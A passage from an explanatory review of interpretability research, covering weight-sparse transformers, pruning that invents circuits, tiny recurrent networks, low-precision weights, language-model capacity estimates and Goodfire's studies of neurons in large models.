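They give two reasons for the second result. A wider model has more freedom in choosing which neurons to connect, and each neuron has fewer connections. The effect is easy to calculate for a single square matrix with 1 million nonzero weights:

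| Neurons per layer | Total entries in the matrix | Inputs per neuron | Bits needed to locate each nonzero weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 100 | 8.1 |
| 32,000 | 1 billion | 31 | 11.4 |

The last column measures the freedom to choose which weights are nonzero. If L of N possible weights are nonzero and L is much smaller than N, recording their positions takes about log₂(eN/L) bits per nonzero weight. Unlike a dense matrix, a sparse one carries information in its pattern of connections as well as in the values of its weights, so the wider model can represent more with the same number of nonzero weights.

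This result counts strongly against the claim that size itself makes models harder to interpret, since the larger models had more capacity and smaller circuits. But it doesn't show that every kind of excess capacity is harmless, because these models have many neurons but few connections. The extra neurons let unrelated features stay separate, while duplicating a computation would use up scarce connections. An ordinary network gains both neurons and connections as it grows, and doubling the width of its layers quadruples the number of weights between them. If extra neurons help and extra connections hurt, ordinary growth could make a network either easier or harder to interpret.

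Gao and colleagues also tested whether a circuit still works when each node can take only two values, in effect "on" and "off". If it does, a researcher doesn't have to explain how strongly each node activates. The results were noisy, but circuits generally tolerated this restriction better in larger models with the same number of nonzero weights. They also tolerated it better when more weights were nonzero, even though that made the circuits larger, so having fewer connections does not improve every aspect of interpretability.

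Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, separated width from sparsity in another way. They trained 35 small models with dense weights on children's stories and, in most of them, let only the most active neurons in each MLP layer pass on their output. They scored each neuron by having a language model describe what activated it, then predict from that description alone whether the neuron would be active on new passages, a test on which guessing would be right half the time.

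| Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | None | 56.5% |
| 1,024 | None | 60.5% |
| 8,192 | None | 66.7% |
| 8,192 | 8 | 86.6% |

The second and fourth models had the same loss. Most of the improvement came from the limit. Making the dense model 32 times as wide did not make its neurons harder to describe and may have made them slightly easier, though the margins of error for the narrowest and widest models just touch.

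Extra width also compensated for the cost of sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues fitted the loss of all 35 models with a formula:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

M is the width in multiples of 256 neurons, and K is the number of neurons that can be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%, and making the layer about 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. In a further experiment, a dense layer was trained to imitate a sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts for a layer that has to compress.

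### When pruning invents a circuit

Drori also tested whether the circuits that pruning finds are the ones the model uses, working with two-layer models trained on simple stories. In one test, Drori pruned a model to follow a nonsensical rule in which a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods," continues with "is" after a male name and with "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy. The ordinary task of choosing between "he" and "she" took about 10. The difference in size is reassuring, but pruning should not have found a circuit for the nonsensical rule.

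In other circuits, pruning changed what the parts did. One attention head attended strongly to a person's name in the full model but equally to everything in the pruned version. A node in another circuit distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

Pruned circuits could also generalise differently from the model. Drori used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun should match the first person. The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it was not using this shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of these produced circuits that used only the shortcut and nearly always failed on same-gender pairs.

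The rescaling step that also contributes to self-repair partly explains this. When most of the nodes are deleted, it amplifies the rest so much that a few weak contributions can decide the answer. When Drori held the rescaling at its original strength, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so holding the rescaling fixed is not enough.

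A reply to Drori's post, from someone who works on parameter decomposition, suggests another cause. With many nodes to choose from, pruning can delete a combination whose effects happen to cancel out. The reply recommends an adversarial test like VPD's to expose circuits produced this way.

These results show a flaw in the pruning method, and Drori says they reveal little about sparse training itself. Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues set them to average values. Using averages might have given more faithful but larger circuits, with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

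Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not pass a stricter test, causal scrubbing. This test replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's activation with its activation on other text, and also swaps activations that are supposed to mean the same thing. The bracket counter has stronger support than most of the circuits, because the unpruned model made the predicted mistakes. It is unclear whether the 16-fold difference in circuit size would persist under a stricter pruning method.

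### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problems of pruning is to study individual weights without choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description can tell when a given weight matters. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
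2. Show these places to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python rules that try to pick them out.
3. Test each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't.
4. Keep the best rule and test it on new text.

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it only where the rule applies brings the increase down to 0.00002, the rule recovers 95% of the effect. If restoring it only everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.00036, those other places account for 10%. The rule's score is the lower of 95% and 90% (100% − 10%), so it is 90%. A weight passes if its score is at least 75% and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. The limit on how much text the rule covers excludes rules that score well by applying almost everywhere.

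They applied the test to samples of nonzero MLP weights from four models. The reliable rate in the table counts only weights that clearly passed on average over ten new texts.

| Model | Passed on one new text | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

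One weight in the first model matters almost only at the Python keywords "import" and "from". In the same model, a neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, with separate weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Describing the neuron as a number detector would leave out this distinction between the weights.

Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable description. The true share of weights that can be described may be higher than the remaining 15%, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and so couldn't express an idea such as "inside an open string". The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The test also shows when a weight matters, but not what it computes.

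The gap between sparse and dense models partly reflects how much a single weight can matter. In the sparse models, some weights noticeably affected the loss, and about a quarter of those passed the test reliably. The dense models had very few weights with a noticeable effect. They could still contain interpretable groups of weights, which this test would miss, just as it would miss the four copies of a ReLU neuron.

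### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models are easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros prevent this. An H100, a chip widely used for AI, can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose circuits. Many neurons also stop responding during training and are wasted. Gao and colleagues think better software could help, but they don't expect these models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

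They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. On more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team argues that the main benefit of weight sparsity is certainty that few parts interact and that no connection is a side effect of overlapping features. Weights of exactly zero guarantee this for nodes, but when a concept is spread over several nodes, its connections can still be hard to follow.

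Milder sparsity may not bring the same benefits. Yan and colleagues could ablate two of four circuits with little effect in the sparsely trained model, which had kept about a third of its weights and had no limit on its activations. This is weak evidence against the original method, which kept far fewer weights, but it suggests that setting a moderate number of weights to zero isn't enough.

### From sparse models back to dense ones

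Since sparse training takes too much compute to use on the largest models, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an existing dense model with the same number of layers and linked the two with "bridges". Before every attention and MLP block, one bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates in the opposite direction.

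Besides matching activations, the bridges are trained so that the combined system gives the same output as the dense model, whether the dense model processes the first few layers and the sparse model finishes or the other way round. Otherwise the sparse model could reach the same answers in a different way. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense layers, but there are too many, so Gao and colleagues used only those that switch between the models once.

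They tested the bridges on two behaviours of a four-layer dense model. First, they took a channel in the sparse model that encodes the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. Second, they altered a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

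These tests show that a feature in the sparse model can correspond to one the dense model uses. But Gao and colleagues chose both channels by hand, and changing one feature doesn't show that the two models compute it in the same way or share the rest of the circuit.

Sparse and dense models trained separately may not share circuits, and it is hard to tell whether they do. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained 416-million-parameter transformers to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. They then compared circuits from a dense version with circuits from one in which 75% of the weights were zero. Groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than chance. Lists of the ten most important attention heads overlapped much more when a fixed rule chose between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply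 when Sheng and Fu chose between them at random. No bridges connected these models, so the result doesn't show that bridges would fail.

A cheaper approach is to make part of an existing model sparse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave each attention head a gate for every pair of tokens. A closed gate stops information from passing between the two. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's loss below a target:

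minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the target τ and eases when it is above. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections between tokens, which is fewer than ten per head in a 64-token passage, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

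Circuits in the sparser models used up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. Draye and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in ordinary attention is redundant. This method lets the model reorganise its computation as connections disappear, unlike deleting weights afterwards, so the simpler circuits may differ from those in the original model. The method also leaves the weights dense, so any polysemantic neurons in the MLP layers remain.

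Those neurons may be a smaller obstacle than the case for sparse training assumes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits made of MLP neurons in ordinary language models are about as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. If this holds widely, researchers could trace many circuits in existing models without retraining them. A small circuit would still have to pass the kind of test that Drori's circuits failed.

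## Small, narrow and low-precision networks

Sparse training limits a model's connections, but often adds neurons. Giving a network little capacity from the start tests more directly whether excess capacity hides the algorithm it learns. Researchers have tried this by using very few neurons, penalising the information a network passes on, or storing each weight in one or two bits. The first two methods have produced readable algorithms on small tasks, but the third made a known algorithm harder to see.

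### Networks of one to four units

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained very small recurrent networks to predict the choices of individual animals and people. Each network carries a short list of numbers, called its state, from one step to the next. In one task, a monkey repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which gives a reward more often. The better option changes without warning. The network receives the monkey's last choice and its outcome, updates its state, and predicts the next choice.

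The researchers compared these networks with more than 30 classical models from psychology, which are hand-written rules for updating the value of each option. In every animal dataset, a network with a given number of units predicted choices better than any classical model that tracked the same number of quantities. Predictions stopped improving beyond two units for the monkeys and four for mice on a harder task.

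Networks with only one or two units still have 40 to 80 parameters, while the classical models have 2 to 10. The networks also needed 500 to 3,000 choices from each animal before they outperformed the classical models.

A network with one unit is easy to read because a single number describes its state. Ji-An and colleagues used the log odds of choosing the first option:

L = log(P(first) / P(second))

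Plotting the change in L against L for each of the four combinations of choice and reward in the monkey task gave four curves that describe the whole algorithm. For one monkey, the curves bent in a way that none of the classical models predicted, which suggests that how fast the monkey learned depended on how strong its preference already was.

Ji-An and colleagues found another rule in a two-unit network. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option drifted towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero. When they added this rule to a classical model, the model predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did, which is good evidence that they had interpreted the network correctly.

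The method gets harder to apply as tasks become more complex. On human tasks with more options, the best networks had 5 to 20 units. The researchers could no longer plot a network's whole state, so they used linear regressions to summarise how it changed.

### Turning the smallest network into a program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process from training to explanation. Their method, MIPS, handles tasks on lists of numbers, such as adding two binary numbers or keeping a running total:

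1. Search for the smallest recurrent network that gets every test answer right, training five networks of each size tried.
2. Simplify its weights without changing its output.
3. Group its states into clusters and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Find short formulas for how the labels change, and write them out as Python code.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The benchmark included only tasks that the networks learned perfectly, so MIPS failed on about half of these small networks even though none of them made errors. These results don't show how much the small size helped, which would require running MIPS on larger networks too.

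The method worked best on the network for binary addition. The network's states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits, the current output digit and the carry. The extracted program adds column by column and carries, as people do on paper. Michaud and colleagues proved that the program is correct for all binary numbers.

Yet the weights of the smallest networks typically looked random before step 2. Suppose a network updates its state h to Wh + Vx, where x is the input, and computes its output from Uh. For any invertible matrix A, a second network with the state Ah and the matrices AWA⁻¹, AV and UA⁻¹ gives exactly the same output. Its units can hold mixtures of the quantities in h, as synchronised neurons can. The second network needs no more units than the first, so removing excess capacity doesn't prevent this mixing.

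The simplification step can greatly change the extracted code. For summing the last five numbers, the program extracted without this step was correct, but it updated five entangled variables using constants such as 483 and −187. The program extracted with the step was also correct, and it stored the last five numbers and added them up.

Most of the failures that Michaud and colleagues describe have one of two causes. Some networks were slightly noisy, so the table of state changes contained a few wrong numbers and no simple formula fitted it. Others used continuous quantities, for instance to compute which number had appeared most often, so they had no discrete states to label.

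### Charging for information

A penalty on information can discourage both duplicate and mixed variables. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (2023), gave a recurrent network five state variables and passed each one through a noisy channel. The channel multiplies the variable z by a learned number m and adds noise with a learned variance s. Its cost is

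½(m²z² + s − 1 − ln s)

The penalty is zero when m is 0 and s is 1, because the channel then transmits only noise. Training minimises the prediction error plus β times the total penalty, so a channel stays open only if it reduces the error by more than β times its own penalty.

Duplicate channels increase the total penalty under this rule. Suppose m²z² averages 1. One channel with a noise variance of 0.01 has a penalty of about 2.3. Averaging two copies with a noise variance of 0.02 each gives the same precision, but their combined penalty is about 3.9. Mixtures also increase the penalty, because each variable has its own update rule and every input to that rule is penalized. If two variables are mixtures of the underlying quantities, each update rule generally needs both variables as inputs.

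Miller and colleagues first tested this on choices made by a simulated agent that tracks two values, one per option. Training closed three of the five channels, and the two remaining variables closely followed the agent's values. On choices made by rats, the network predicted about as well as the best hand-made model and an unrestricted network. The network started with more variables than it needed, and the penalty reduced their number, which Ji-An and colleagues had kept small by choosing the number of units.

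*Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* extends the method to a more complex task with 41 people and again reports a small set of interpretable variables. But its network was first trained on data from a hand-made model of the participants, so some of the structure may come from that model.

### One or two bits per weight

A network can also have many neurons but very few possible values for each weight. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, Li (2024) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113. In the binary version, most weights could only be −1 or +1. The ternary version also allowed 0. Li thought discrete weights might lead to a discrete algorithm that is easier to interpret.

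The binary and ternary networks both learned the familiar kind of algorithm based on a few frequencies, but with more noise. A formula with a single frequency explained the neurons' activity best in an ordinary network, less well in the ternary network, and least well in the binary one. Poorer performance can't explain this ordering, because the binary network had a lower test loss (about 0.01) than the ternary one (about 0.03).

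A rough calculation suggests that the noise comes from rounding the weights. Suppose a neuron should respond to one direction in the residual stream. For a typical direction, rounding each weight to −1 or +1 produces a vector with a cosine similarity of √(2/π), or about 0.80, to the original. Only about 64% of the new vector's squared length lies along the intended direction, and the rest picks up other signals. Training can adjust other parts of the network to compensate, but coarse weights still tend to add noise, and they don't reduce the number of neurons to explain.

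Li doubts that such networks would learn better algorithms, since an ordinary network could always use the same weights. But an ordinary network may not learn those weights just because it could use them. Ordinary networks could also use sparse weights, for example, but rarely do unless training forces them to. The experiment is also limited because Li could not get the networks to train with binary input and output tables. The tables therefore kept full precision and could still place the numbers accurately on circles. Li also didn't establish which version of the circular algorithm the networks used.

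### Wider networks can be more alike

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that large networks agreed with each other more than small ones did, even though small networks have fewer ways to solve a task. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, such as remembering the last signal on several channels or tracking a position from speed and direction. Each condition had 50 networks with different random starts, and training stopped at the same error threshold for all networks on a task. The experiment is one of the few that vary width while holding the task and the final loss roughly fixed.

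"Solution degeneracy" here means variation between trained networks, not freedom in the weights of a single one. Huang and colleagues measured this variation in dynamics, weights and behaviour. They compared how the networks' states evolve over time, ignoring rotations. They measured the distance between two networks' weights after matching their units as well as possible. They also measured how much the networks' errors differed on sequences or delays twice as long as those in training.

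| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| L1 or low-rank penalty | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Harder task | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Stronger feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |

Width's effect on dynamics is the most relevant to interpretability, and it depends on how the network trains. Huang and colleagues scaled the networks to keep feature learning about equally strong at every width. Without this scaling, the widest networks on the memory task moved towards the lazy regime and their dynamics became more varied. The trend stayed the same on the other tasks.

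The evidence for an effect on weights is less convincing. Huang and colleagues compared networks of different widths by dividing the distance between two weight matrices by the number of weights. If matching weights in N-unit networks typically differ by δ, the distance before division is about Nδ. Dividing by the number of weights, N², gives δ/N, which halves when the width doubles even if δ stays the same.

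Méloux and colleagues also trained their logic-gate networks to a fixed loss and found that wider ones had far more valid explanations. The two findings are compatible because one is about differences between networks and the other is about how many explanations fit a single network. In modular addition with p = 23, two wide layers that both learn all 11 frequencies look alike, though each contains many subsets of frequencies that could do the task. If a layer had room for only four frequencies, there would be 330 possible sets, and two networks could learn different ones by chance.

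Very small networks can also differ in the type of solution they find. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes a two-neuron network that solved its task in several distinct ways, depending on its starting weights. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for the same task and loss, and recommends checking any proposed mechanism across training runs. In a later summary of their results, Huang and Rajan (2026) advise researchers to use larger networks to find a shared mechanism and smaller ones to get a variety of solutions.

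An algorithm can also be harder to see in a network that is too narrow than in a wider one. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports on networks with 16 to 512 hidden neurons trained on modular arithmetic. Those with 128 or fewer never reached near-perfect accuracy, while those with 192 or more exceeded 99% in all three runs. Each neuron's input weights tended towards two values, forming a square wave, and this pattern was weakest in the narrowest networks. However, traces of the algorithm were present at every width. The researchers could extract idealised models even from early checkpoints that performed poorly, and these models were much more accurate than the networks themselves.

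### When a small model stands in for a large one

Working out a small model's algorithm may not explain how a large model does the same task, even if both reach the same loss. The large model can represent solutions that don't fit in the small one, and training may produce one of those. For example, two sine neurons can solve modular addition exactly, but studying them would not reveal that a 512-neuron ReLU network combines 11 frequencies.

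Even networks of the same size can perform equally well using different algorithms. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that penalises a new network when its activity is linearly predictable from that of earlier ones. Networks trained without this penalty usually hold a memory by settling into a stable state, but the new networks stored it in constantly changing activity and sometimes did better under unfamiliar conditions.

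Training a small model to imitate a large one makes their behaviour more similar, but it doesn't preserve the large model's parts. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one eight times as wide, the copy's normalised squared error was about 8%, but the smaller layer was harder to interpret. The work of a typical sparse neuron was spread over about 20 dense ones, and one dense neuron combined four unrelated roles, including predicting words for body parts and predicting expressions of time.

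Ji-An and colleagues also used imitation when they had little data per person, training tiny networks on the predictions of a large one. The substitution problem matters less in this case because they wanted to explain the person's choices and could check the tiny network directly against those choices.

The researchers ran into this problem when they studied a larger network trained to earn rewards in a two-stage choice task. Earlier research had taken the network's choices as evidence that it planned ahead using a model of where each action leads. Plots of its changing preferences looked more like Bayesian inference, which updates a belief about which option is currently better. But the simple Bayesian model predicts a single change in preference for each starting preference and outcome, while the network produced a range of changes because its state also reflected earlier inputs. The Bayesian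 model was a good approximation, but the researchers had to examine the large network to find what it left out.

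## How legibility changes with size in large models

A small model can solve a task differently from a large one, so researchers have to study large models directly to learn how size affects legibility. Measurements so far suggest that larger language models use more neurons to predict each token, but there is little sign that individual neurons get harder to describe. These measurements don't show whether the additional neurons are surplus.

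### Do language models have capacity to spare?

One way to measure a model's capacity is to train it on random data, which it can only memorise because there is no pattern to learn. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used this method on GPT-style models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. The amount the models memorised rose with the size of the random dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

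Other tests give lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) reports that models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each invented fact 1,000 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for models that had to memorise random labels. The table applies each figure to Marin 535B-A23B, an open 535-billion-parameter model that finished its main training in November 2026.

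| What the models memorised | Bits per parameter | Implied capacity of Marin |
|---|---|---|
| Random data | 3.6 | 1.9 trillion bits |
| Invented facts | 2 | 1.1 trillion bits |
| Random labels | 0.8 | 0.4 trillion bits |

Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that Marin was trained on 18 trillion tokens, or about 34 per parameter. To reproduce that text exactly, the model would have to store everything it could not predict. Before researchers thinned out its attention, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model had a loss of 2.25, or about 3.2 bits per token. At that rate, Marin would have to store 58 trillion bits, 30 times the highest estimate of its capacity. Marin presumably predicts text better than OLMo, but even at 1 bit per token it would need nine times that capacity.

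These estimates are rough, because they extrapolate from much smaller models and ignore repeated passages, which would reduce the amount to store. But the gap is wide enough to conclude that a model like Marin could not fit its training data exactly, so it is not overparameterized. Morris and colleagues found that once a dataset exceeds a model's capacity, the model memorises less about individual examples and starts to generalise. Because a large language model can't fit its training data, it is also unlikely to contain complete clones like those Doimo and colleagues found.

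Factual knowledge alone could take up a lot of capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. However, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The estimates differ partly because they count different things as knowledge, and probably also because of how often each fact appears in training. Many facts appear only a few times in web text, so a model may fail to learn them even if it has the capacity.

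The evidence of a surplus is clearer for the precision of the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding each weight to 8 bits did not reduce the amount a model could store, while rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. The extra precision makes the model's files larger but adds no neurons for a researcher to explain.

Marin also skips most of its parameters on any one token, using only 23 billion, or 4% of the total. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Marin's router chooses 8 out of 384, and two further experts always run. The skipped parameters are not surplus, because other tokens use them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts that used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, and these stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than ordinary models of the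 same total size. The skipped experts must therefore hold much of the model's knowledge.

A large language model has far too little capacity to memorise its training text, but far more than it needs for most single behaviours. For example, a model with 410 million parameters already does the name task almost perfectly. A researcher who studies one behaviour in a large model will therefore find many parts that the behaviour does not need but that are essential for other behaviours.

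### Early comparisons of large and small models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023) used more than 120,000 human responses to measure how well people understood 767 units from nine image models. In this study, neither larger models nor larger datasets made the units easier to interpret. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the latest ones seemed harder.

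The nine models differed in architecture and training as well as size, so the study could not isolate the effect of capacity. It also could not separate the clarity of the units from the quality of the pictures used to display them, since misleading pictures can make a person misunderstand a clear unit. This matters for GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, because its last layer became readable after later improvements to its architecture.

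*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) tested whether circuit methods work on a large language model by studying how the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. The usual methods worked, identifying a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks that produce the answer's letter. Explaining what these parts do was harder. Some heads seemed to look for the nth item in a list, but this accounted for only part of their behavior when the researchers replaced the labels A, B, C and D with random ones.

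A study listed by MATS, a research training programme, compared seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It tested how few neurons were needed to detect each of over 100 features, such as the text's language or topic. On average, larger models represented a feature with fewer neurons, although the pattern varied by feature. Early layers seemed to represent many features with overlapping combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that appeared dedicated to one feature.

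### Coarse neurons and fine ones

Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, tested size more directly by training versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. According to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the October 2026 essay on this work, the networks were broadly readable at every size, but each neuron covered less in the larger ones. A small network might have one neuron for all kinds of car, while a larger one would have separate neurons for many specific kinds.

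Superposition predicts instead that unrelated features will start to share neurons. Cammarata also tested this with the original InceptionV1, according to the Chinese technology site Leiphone's summary of the essay (2026). Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The 10 neurons remained readable but became broader. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing about 10 detectors for curves at different angles.

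This differs from the toy models, where scarcity led unrelated features to share a dimension, because those models had no coarser concepts available. Their features were independent random numbers that the network had to reproduce separately, so there was nothing useful to learn about two features together. Curves at different angles have a lot in common, and a later layer can use the fact that a curve is present. A network with limited capacity can therefore give up detail instead of mixing unrelated features. Which it does probably depends on how closely related its features are and how much the lost detail matters for the task.

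If this pattern holds generally, a large network makes finer distinctions than a small one, rather than just adding copies of what the small one has. Researchers therefore have more to explain, and each explanation is more specific. If the finer distinctions improve the network's answers, the capacity used to make them is not excess.

Cammarata also re-examined the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, which seemed to have nothing in common. According to Leiphone, Cammarata now describes it as detecting V shapes, including foxes' faces and jets of water, and responding in the opposite direction to round shapes. In another example, a network seemed to store information about cars in a set of neurons for dogs, as superposition would predict. Cammarata found that no later neuron uses that combination.

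### What counts as one job

In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons in most current language models multiply two signals together, so they can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the two signs can mean different things.

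In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The rise from 1.7% to 90% in the new study doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models, the tools and the standard for a good explanation all changed too. For example, an automated tool listed several unrelated functions for a neuron in the new study that responds to the *Titanic*. Many of these turned out to be places where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it analyzed only the preceding text.

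The standard for "one job" is also debatable. Cammarata treats the figure as a rough guide, saying it depends on how many weak activations a researcher includes and how broadly a concept is defined. The essay attributes much of what looks like polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one thing and expands to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair.

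Someone who watched the "diy" neuron develop can see how its responses to the letters and the phrase are connected, but a description of the finished neuron still has to mention both. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists five criteria that researchers use for a single meaning, including responding to a coherent set of inputs, having a short description and playing one causal role. A unit can meet one of them and fail another. The "diy" neuron may have a coherent history but lack a short description, so two researchers could agree on everything it does and still disagree on whether it has a single meaning.

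Other evidence favours looking beyond single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compares the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. Explanations based on the components were more complete and easier to understand. But AlexNet is older than InceptionV1 and lacks the architectural improvements that Cammarata credits for cleaner neurons, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

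### Testing the neurons of one large model

A month after the essay, Goodfire published more systematic evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

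This result reduces the work of explaining a single prediction, because a researcher can ignore most of the active neurons. It also makes a neuron easier to describe, because its weak activations tend to be its least coherent ones and seem to matter little. But this doesn't mean 92.2% of the neurons could be deleted, since a neuron that is weak on one token may be among the strongest on the next.

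Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them in plain language. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, using only its description | 95% correct |
| Replace the neuron's strong activations with values guessed from its description | Recovers 73% of the damage from ablating it, out of the most that could be recovered |
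| Write new text that should activate the neuron | Stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The first test is fairly easy because random text rarely has anything to do with a given neuron's topic, so even a vague description should often be enough. The second is much harder because it requires the activation's strength at each token and checks the effect on the model's output. A 27% shortfall is modest for one neuron, but errors could build up if someone replaced all the neurons at once, as errors did when Yan and colleagues approximated all the weight matrices in GPT-2 small.

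The third test is the best evidence that the descriptions capture something general, because the agents could not have copied the new text from their examples. But text written to activate a neuron tests only the roles in its description, so it will not reveal any others. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, although they found that most have either one role or one that matters far more than the others.

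In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) argues that these results depend heavily on the texts used. One purpose of interpretability is to predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations, and an explanation that works on ordinary text may not do that. testingthewaters suggests testing the neurons on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and tokens known to cause strange behaviour. The reply also proposes that an explanation should reveal more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

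Goodfire sells interpretability, so it benefits if people believe large models are readable. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to want outside replications, and some have already appeared.

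### A smaller share of a larger number

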